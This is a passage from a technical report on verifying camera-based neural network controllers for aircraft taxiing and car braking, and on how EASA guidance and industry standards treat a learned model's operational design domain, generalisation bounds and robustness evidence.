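Sydney Katz and colleagues checked two properties: that the aircraft stays within 10 m of the centre line, and that the controller brings it close to the line and keeps it there. For the second property, the aircraft may start up to 10 m from the line at an angle of up to 10 degrees either way. These starting positions and angles cover about 30% of the cells. When Cai and colleagues reran the original method, the set of reachable cells shrank to 661, or 4%, after 22 seconds and then stopped changing. The first property cannot hold for all of these starts, because an aircraft that starts at 10 m pointing outwards crosses the limit at once, whatever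 the controller does.

Sydney Katz and colleagues report guarantees for both properties but give no running time. Cai and colleagues needed 51 hours of computing for a somewhat more precise version of the calculation.

The second result is that an aircraft steering by the generator's pictures ends up near the centre line, for every start in the given range and every sequence of latent values between −0.8 and 0.8. This covers every one of the infinitely many pictures the generator can produce from those values, but it does not extend to pictures from a real camera.

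### Between the generator and the camera

The verified images come from a small generator that imitates a larger one. The larger generator imitates its training images, which come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11 rather than a real taxiway. The proof would carry over to a real aircraft if, for each position, the small generator could produce every image the aircraft's camera could take there.

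To test part of this, Sydney Katz and colleagues used a *recall* metric, which measures how much of the range of plausible pictures the generator reproduces. A generator that produced the same picture for every latent value would be easy to verify, and its low recall would expose the problem. But they measured recall on the generator's training pictures, so a high score shows only that it reproduces the range of those pictures. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

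In the two-pixel camera example, a condition missing from the generator can make the controller's estimate wrong. When the aircraft is on the centre line, with p = 0 and z = 0.5, the camera records two pixels of 0.5. If a shadow falls across the left half of the view and takes 0.4 off the left pixel, the picture becomes (0.1, 0.5) and the controller estimates p = −0.2. The proof that the estimate always equals p is still correct, because it covers only images the generator can produce, and the generator has no shadows.

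The generator can produce the picture (0.1, 0.5), with p = −0.2 and z = 0.3. A recall score that compared pictures without their positions would count it as covered. But the generator has to produce the right picture for each state. Checking this is harder because it requires real pictures with accurately measured positions in each kind of weather and light.

Adding shadows to the training pictures would probably help, but training does not guarantee that every shadow has a latent input that produces it. A rare shadow may affect the training score so little that the generator leaves it out. The verifier would not detect the omission, and the proof might even become easier because it would have fewer pictures to cover.

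### Tighter bounds on the same pictures

Cai and colleagues worked on the other source of doubt, the looseness of the calculation. The original method bounds the steering angle over a cell and then adds it to the heading, as if the two were unrelated. Suppose the aircraft is on the line, the estimates are correct, and the heading θ lies between 0 and 1 degree. The steering angle is then −0.44θ, which lies between −0.44 and 0 degrees. Over one second the heading changes by about the steering angle, so adding the separate bounds gives a new heading between −0.44 and 1 degree. But because the steering angle depends on the heading, the new heading is about θ − 0.44θ = 0.56θ, which lies between 0 and 0.56 degrees.

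*Composition* keeps this dependence by treating the generator, the controller and the motion as one calculation. *Unrolling* does the same over several consecutive seconds, so the method rounds the result up to whole cells less often. Each further second adds two latent inputs, so two seconds require six inputs in total.

| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after 2 s | Cells left at the end | Computing time |
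|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 661 | not given |
| Composition, one second at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Composition, two seconds at a time | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The original method's final region has 661 cells and the best one has 240, so the original is 175% larger. The paper's conclusion calls this a reduction of 175%, but it is a reduction of 64%. The difference between methods can determine whether a proof succeeds. When the cells were twice as wide and twice as high, and the aircraft started within 9 m of the line, only the two-second version could show that it stays within 10 m. That version took 165 days of computing on a single machine, for images of 128 pixels.

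The method was also tested on a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels. In the colour version, the generator outputs 24 times as many values as the one for the taxiway. When it analysed one step at a time with a convolutional controller, the method could not prove any of the 10,000 cells safe, even for a car that was almost standing still 60 m from the obstacle. The cells are 60 cm long, and a car at 0.3 m/s moves at most 1.5 cm between two commands. That is enough to touch the next cell, so the method marks all of that cell as reachable and repeats this all the way to the obstacle. Analysing three steps together and halving the rate of commands left only 7.4% of the cells undecided.

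Cai and colleagues let each of the braking system's four latent inputs vary by only 0.01 either way, but they describe the generator as drawing these inputs from a standard normal distribution. A random draw falls within 0.01 of zero about 0.8% of the time, and all four draws do so about four times in a billion. The braking proofs therefore cover only a tiny fraction of what the generator can produce. Cai and colleagues also say that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

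### The gap as an explicit assumption

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, turn the gap into a condition that one can write down. Let h(s, ω) be the real picture in state s under conditions ω, and g(s, z) the generated picture with latent inputs z. They assume that for every s and ω there is some z with

‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

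The state s is the same on both sides, so a real picture can't be matched with one generated for a different position. If the assumption holds, a verifier can cover the real pictures by allowing every generated picture to change by up to ε.

For the two-pixel camera, the shadowed picture (0.1, 0.5) is at a distance of 0.28 from (0.3, 0.3), the closest generated picture with p = 0. An ε of 0.28 would include the shadow, and the verifier would correctly report that the estimate can be wrong by 0.2. As with pixel noise, ε has to stay small for the proof to succeed.

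To test the assumption, Ma and colleagues took real pictures that the generator was not trained on and searched for latent inputs that reproduced each one as closely as possible. The average error fell quickly as they raised the number of latent inputs from 2 to 64. The search may miss the best match, so the true errors may be lower than the measured ones. But the assumption is about the worst picture, and the test reports an average. If 999 pictures have an error of 0.01 and one has an error of 1, the average is about 0.011. The test also doesn't measure the error in conditions that nobody photographed.

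The method gives up full coverage of the starting states to save time. It draws N of them at random, verifies each for all latent values over a fixed number of steps, and concludes that with probability 1 − δ, a random start is safe with probability at least

(share verified) − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N).

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts and δ = 0.05, which makes the deduction about 0.03, so the guarantee is 97% even if every start passes. Reducing the deduction to one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion starts.

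They applied this to a taxiing aircraft, a simulated car, a drone and a small model car in a miniature city. Only the model car has a physical camera. They made its generator by adapting the simulated car's generator to the new surroundings with 400 hand-labelled photographs. The images for the aircraft and both cars are still only 8 by 16 pixels, while the drone's are 64 by 64.

### Drawing the picture from geometry

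A generator trained on examples comes with no list of what it leaves out. Omissions are easier to see in a geometric camera model, such as the one Santa Cruz and Shoukry built for landing, because someone wrote down everything the model includes.

The basic rule is that of a pinhole camera, in which a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead appears X/Z times the focal length from the middle of the picture. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a runway edge 22.5 m to the left appears 11.25 pixels left of the middle from 1,000 m away, and 12.5 pixels from 900 m. For every distance in between, the edge appears between these two positions. A verifier can therefore bound where the runway appears for a whole box of aircraft positions without using any training pictures.

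This replacement rests on the geometry of perspective, which is much firmer evidence than a recall score. But that geometry accounts for little beyond the outline of the runway, and Cai and colleagues consider geometric models unsuitable for complex scenes. A generator gives a richer picture than a geometric model, but nobody can list what it omits, while the geometric model's omissions are known.

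The annual verification competition has a test set, dist_shift_2023, in which a trained generator has a narrower task. It slants one image of a handwritten digit, with latent inputs controlling the change, and passes the result to a classifier. The verifier has to show that the classifier gives the right answer for every latent value in a small region. The set was still in use in 2026, when Ladner and colleagues listed it among those that the tool ACT entered. It tests a realistic kind of change that small independent pixel changes would miss. But each proof starts from one digit image, and whether the generated slants match those of real handwriting again depends on the generator's training.

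### Error rates in place of the camera

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) do not model the pictures. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental network from Boeing for the same taxiing task. Its input is a colour picture of 360 by 200 pixels and it has 24 layers, so it is far larger than the controller in the 2021 study. They ran it on 11,108 labelled pictures from Boeing and counted its mistakes.

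The distance from the centre line was divided into five classes and the heading into three. Of 7,035 pictures in which the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, the network classified 4,748 as straight, 2,139 as turned left and 148 as turned right. The model of the system replaces the camera and network with a random draw weighted by these frequencies. If the aircraft is pointing straight, the estimate is "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with 0.304 and "right" with 0.021. A second set of probabilities does the same for the distance. The size of the network and its pictures then no longer matters, and a program for analysing random processes can calculate the chance of leaving the taxiway within a given number of steps.

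An accident could begin with two needless right turns. An aircraft on the line and pointing straight should keep going straight. By the published figures, the controller does so 61% of the time, turns right 27% of the time and turns left 12%. A second right turn takes the heading beyond the permitted 35 degrees. The chance of exceeding that limit in the first two steps is about 1%.

This calculation uses estimated error rates, so it gives no guarantee for individual pictures. Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the 11,108 pictures are representative and that conditions do not change over time. Their model also assigns zero probability to any mistake they never observed. For example, in 398 pictures with the aircraft far to the left, the network never placed it on the right. But a mistake with a true rate of 0.75% would have a 5% chance of not appearing in 398 independent pictures.

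Errors that persist across successive pictures may matter more. The model draws a new error independently at every step, while a real shadow can stay in view for several seconds and cause the same error each time. The same issue affects a safeguard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added, which checks the network's internal values and takes another picture if they look suspicious. This happens for 17.9% of pictures. If the checks were independent, ten failures in a row would occur about three times in 100 million, but ten pictures of the same wet pavement, taken moments apart, could well all fail.

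*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) deals with part of this by separating bright pictures from dark ones. TaxiNet estimates the heading class correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures and 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft is on the line and pointing straight, TaxiNet classifies it as turned left in 621 dark pictures and as straight in 499.

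They then calculated the chance of straying too far from the line over two periods of 20 steps each. The aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and pointing straight, and they assumed the worst case for the remaining probability.

| Light in the two periods | Chance of an error |
|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| dark, then bright | 36.8% |
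| dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| bright or dark at random in every step | 30.7% |

The last row shows the result of using a single set of error rates for all pictures. It overstates the risk in good light tenfold and understates it in the dark by almost half. A verifier of the 2021 kind would not have found this difference if its generator had learned only from bright pictures, because its proof would not have covered dark ones.

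Watson and colleagues also give a rule for light that changes unpredictably. Suppose that, for every starting distribution that meets some condition, the chance of an error in one period is at most ε, whether the period is bright or dark. If the distribution still meets that condition after an error-free period, the chance of an error over k bright or dark periods, in any order, is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 1%, the chance of an error over ten periods is below 9.6%.

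The rule allows the listed conditions in any order, but each condition needs its own error rates. Watson and colleagues divided the taxiway pictures only by light. To add fog or a worn-away centre line, they would need labelled pictures of each for all 15 combinations of distance and heading.

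## What aviation guidance and standards ask of a declared input domain

Evidence about an aircraft system supports its approval only if it covers the conditions in which the system may operate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has set out how it expects applicants to state those conditions for machine-learning systems. Its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, Issue 02 (2024), covers systems that assist or work alongside a person. The paper, which is not yet binding, lists numbered objectives and, for many of them, an "anticipated means of compliance", the kind of evidence that would probably satisfy the objective.

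### The operational design domain

The concept paper distinguishes two domains. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the whole system is designed to work. The *operational design domain* (ODD) refines those conditions for the part of the system that contains the learned model. For a landing system, the operational domain might list runways and weather, and the ODD would add camera properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The ODD is what this report has called the declared domain of the learned part.

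Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the parameters of the operational design domain (ODD) and traces them to the operational domain. A parameter's range may be narrower than in the operational domain if the model performs well enough only in part of it, or occasionally wider if that improves the model. The range may also depend on the value of another parameter. The ODD guides which data the developers collect, what verification has to cover and what the system monitors in flight.

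### ACAS Xu as a list of ranges

Christensen and colleagues describe two ways to write an ODD for ACAS Xu. MLEAP, a research project for EASA on approving machine-learning applications, aligned the ODD with the network's inputs. For the 45 research networks, this approach gives the five ranges of the input box, such as 0 to 60,760 feet for the distance, plus the nine values of τ and the five previous advisories. A verifier can use these constraints directly. The second approach, in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), borrows from the car industry and adds weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time.

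Christensen and colleagues treat the operational design domain (ODD) and the network's input ranges as equivalent for their purposes, and use the input ranges. This is reasonable for checking whether a network reproduces the lookup table, because the network receives neither the weather nor the pilot's reaction time. But it is not enough for checking whether the aircraft stay apart, because input ranges omit the pilot's delay. In the 2019 VCAS study, a delay of up to three seconds made collisions reachable until the researchers limited reversals.

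A list of separate ranges also cannot express limits that link two inputs. For aircraft flying at up to 600 knots, Christensen and colleagues take from the standards an expected closing speed of at most 400 knots when the intruder comes from behind. If it is directly behind on the same heading, this means

v_int − v_own ≤ 675 ft/s.

The input box does not enforce this limit, so it includes an intruder at 1,000 ft/s behind an ownship at 100 ft/s. Many verifiers could include the limit as a constraint because it is a linear inequality, which would leave fewer encounters to check. The applicant would have to justify excluding the others.

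### Generalisation and requirements in Issue 02

Objective LM-04 calls for "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's error rate during development and its error rate in operation:

G = |E_out − E_in|.

A bound states that G stays below some ε with probability at least 1 − δ. One bound in the concept paper is

G < √((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

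where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how complex the family of models is. With d = 10,000, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.23. A model that is wrong on 1% of its training data could then be wrong on 24% of inputs in flight. A hundred million examples reduce the bound to 0.03. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests using a large separate test set instead, which gives a bound that does not depend on the model's complexity. Both kinds of bound assume that the data resemble what the system will meet in operation.

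Objective LM-10 calls for requirements-based verification of the trained model, and IMP-11 calls for the same once the model is part of the complete component. The expected evidence is mainly tests derived from the requirements, with an analysis showing that they cover every requirement. For IMP-11, these tests have to run on the target computer, and again with the neighbouring subsystems and sensors connected. A proof of one of the ten properties from 2017 would count towards these objectives only if the property were one of the system's requirements, and the lookup table is a better candidate for a requirement than those properties are.

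Objective LM-12 concerns stability across the whole operational design domain when inputs fluctuate, for instance through sensor noise. LM-13 concerns robustness in adverse conditions. EASA calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but says they appear "limited to local evaluations". That description fits the proofs about images but is too pessimistic for networks with few inputs, since the 2019 HCAS proof covered all distances and headings on its grid.

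### The proposed Issue 03

EASA published a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds techniques such as reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, and advanced automation in which no person may be present. EASA (2026) still called Issue 03 "proposed" in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September, so its objectives and their numbers may change.

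Christensen and colleagues match the objectives as follows:

| Subject | Issue 02 | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation bound, in advance | LM-04 | S-LM-06 |
| Generalisation bound, checked afterwards | LM-04 and LM-14 | SU-LM-14 |
| Requirements-based verification of the trained model | LM-10 | SU-LM-11 |
| Requirements-based verification of the integrated model | IMP-11 | SU-IMP-06 and SU-IMP-07 |
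| Stability of the trained model | LM-12 | SU-LM-12 |
| Robustness of the trained model | LM-13 | SU-LM-13 |

The first letters of the new numbers show which techniques an objective applies to, presumably S for supervised and U for unsupervised learning. The text of LM-10 is almost unchanged.

Rulemaking has started separately. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act.

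### Is the generalisation gap zero?

Christensen and colleagues claim that their safety nets for HCAS and VCAS have a generalisation gap of exactly zero. A safety net stores a correction for every grid point where a network is wrong and rounds each live input to the grid, so its error rate is zero in both development and operation. This holds no matter how often each grid point occurs in flight, whereas a statistical bound needs representative data. For the grid, the result is stronger than LM-04 requires.

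The zero applies only to the combined system. The HCAS networks themselves are wrong at 0.35% of the grid points. If real encounters were concentrated where the networks make most of their mistakes, a network alone might be wrong 5% of the time in flight. The gap between the two error rates would then be 4.65 percentage points, even though the test covered every grid point.

The result also depends on what counts as an error, which here means disagreement with the table at the nearest grid point. The HCAS grid has distances of 5,000 and 7,000 feet, so the system treats an intruder at 5,900 feet as if it were at 5,000. Suppose the table holds these made-up scores, and the highest wins:

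| Distance | Strong left | Clear of conflict | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ft | 10 | 8 | strong left |
| 7,000 ft | 0 | 9 | clear of conflict |
| 5,900 ft, interpolated | 5.5 | 8.45 | clear of conflict |
| 5,900 ft, rounded to 5,000 ft | 10 | 8 | strong left |

The original implementations interpolate, according to Christensen and colleagues, so the safety net would differ from them at 5,900 feet. The full sweep does not count that difference as an error. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee applies only to the grid and leave continuous intervals to future work.

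Their claim to fulfil LM-12, on stability, is weaker. The system rounds a measured distance of 5,999 feet to 5,000 and one of 6,001 feet to 7,000, so two feet of sensor noise can move the input by 2,000 feet and change the advisory. The sweep confirms that both advisories match the table, but it doesn't show that they are stable under noise. Comparing each grid point with its neighbours would show where small fluctuations can change the advisory.

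The guarantee has little practical meaning outside the reduced domain. The declared domain for HCAS fixes both speeds at 200 ft/s. Christensen and colleagues propose a range check to detect inputs outside the domain and leave the response to the surrounding system. Taken literally, that check would reject almost every real encounter, including one with an aircraft at 201 ft/s. If the check let other speeds through, the rounding would change them to 200 ft/s, and the advisory would be correct for an encounter at that speed rather than the actual one.

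Two further conditions in Issue 02 need separate arguments. One is testing on the target computer, under IMP-11. The study describes training and timing the safety nets on a workstation, and another processor may round differently and so select a different advisory when two are nearly tied. Repeating the sweep would be easy. At the measured speeds, it would take the workstation's processor under a minute for HCAS and about half an hour for VCAS. An aircraft computer would be slower, but it would run the same number of tests.

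The other condition is that, for safety-related systems, the test data should share no data points with the training data. The safety nets use the whole grid for both. The rule presumably exists to catch models that memorise their training data and fail on new inputs. This system never gives its networks a new input, which is a good reason for an exception, but Christensen and colleagues do not include the objective with this rule among those they count as addressed.

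They also say that their argument applies in full to Issue 03. But Issue 03 splits LM-04 into two parts, and the sweep satisfies only the part that concerns checking afterwards. They expect statistical bounds to remain too loose for the other part, which requires a bound in advance.

EASA defines the aim of learning assurance as meeting the requirements "at a specified level of performance". The requirement for completely correct outputs across the grid, which the study's abstract attributes to EASA's guidelines, comes instead from treating the table as the specification.

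### Industry standards for machine learning and robustness

EASA expects industry standards to specify how applicants define the parameters of an ODD. The main candidate comes from a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American publisher of engineering standards for aircraft and cars. StandICT.eu's *EUROCAE WG114 / SAE G34 Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* lists it under its earlier number, AS6983, as a process standard for products "implementing AI". By August 2025, according to slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), its number was ED-324 / ARP6983 and its title covered only machine learning.

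The draft went out for comment that month (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The slides gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but the committee's page at EUROCAE gives 31 December 2026 and lists the document as a draft. Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming in 2026.

ISO/IEC 24029-2, which is not specific to aviation, is a standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Under any standard, a claim of local robustness is well defined only if it states the starting inputs, the largest permitted change and how that change is measured. For ACAS Xu, the measure includes how feet and radians are scaled.

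For stability, EASA adds that the size of the disturbance should be representative of the ODD. Many image proofs would have difficulty meeting this condition because, like the runway and MetaRoom proofs, they allow only tiny disturbances. An applicant would have to show that the real camera's noise and vibration stay within those limits, or prove robustness to larger disturbances.

### The same objectives for a camera network

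The concept paper's examples include a visual landing system and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing, and the same objectives apply to them as to ACAS Xu. But the ODD of a camera network cannot be defined by input ranges alone, because a pixel can take any value from 0 to 255 in fog as well as in sunshine. EASA therefore expects applicants to define some parameters by their meaning, such as the weather or the time of year, and expects experts to review whether the list of parameters is correct and complete.

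| | Compressed ACAS Xu table | Camera network |
|---|---|---|
| Declared domain | ranges or grid values of the inputs | camera properties, and conditions described in words |
| Detecting inputs outside it | comparing numbers with limits | a detector tested on examples |
| Correct output | advisory in the table | label attached to each picture |
| Coverage | every grid point, or every box | representative pictures, including edge cases such as snow and fog |
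| Performance in operation | exact for the rounded system | statistical bound |

Most of the evidence for a camera-based network therefore concerns its training and test data. MLEAP proposed measuring how complex different parts of a data set are, to find those with too few examples, and comparing the training pictures with the test pictures. These methods can reveal an imbalance within a data set or between two data sets, but they are unlikely to reveal that both lack a certain kind of shadow. EASA says that test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, so a proof about a generator's pictures would at best supplement tests with a real camera.

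Objective LM-16, on whether the verification is complete, includes evaluating performance with "coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". If this means every combination of two parameter values, it is far less than full coverage. Suppose the weather is clear or foggy, the light is day or dusk, and the runway is dry or wet. Four pictures cover every pair:

| Weather | Light | Runway |
|---|---|---|
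| clear | day | dry |
| clear | dusk | wet |
| fog | day | wet |
| fog | dusk | dry |

A set of test images can cover every pair of weather, light and runway conditions without showing a wet runway in fog at dusk. For one HCAS network, 1,681 well-chosen grid points would cover every pair of input values, while the full sweep tests all 53,792 points. With a camera, even testing all eight combinations of weather, light and runway condition would leave countless possible images untested within each combination.
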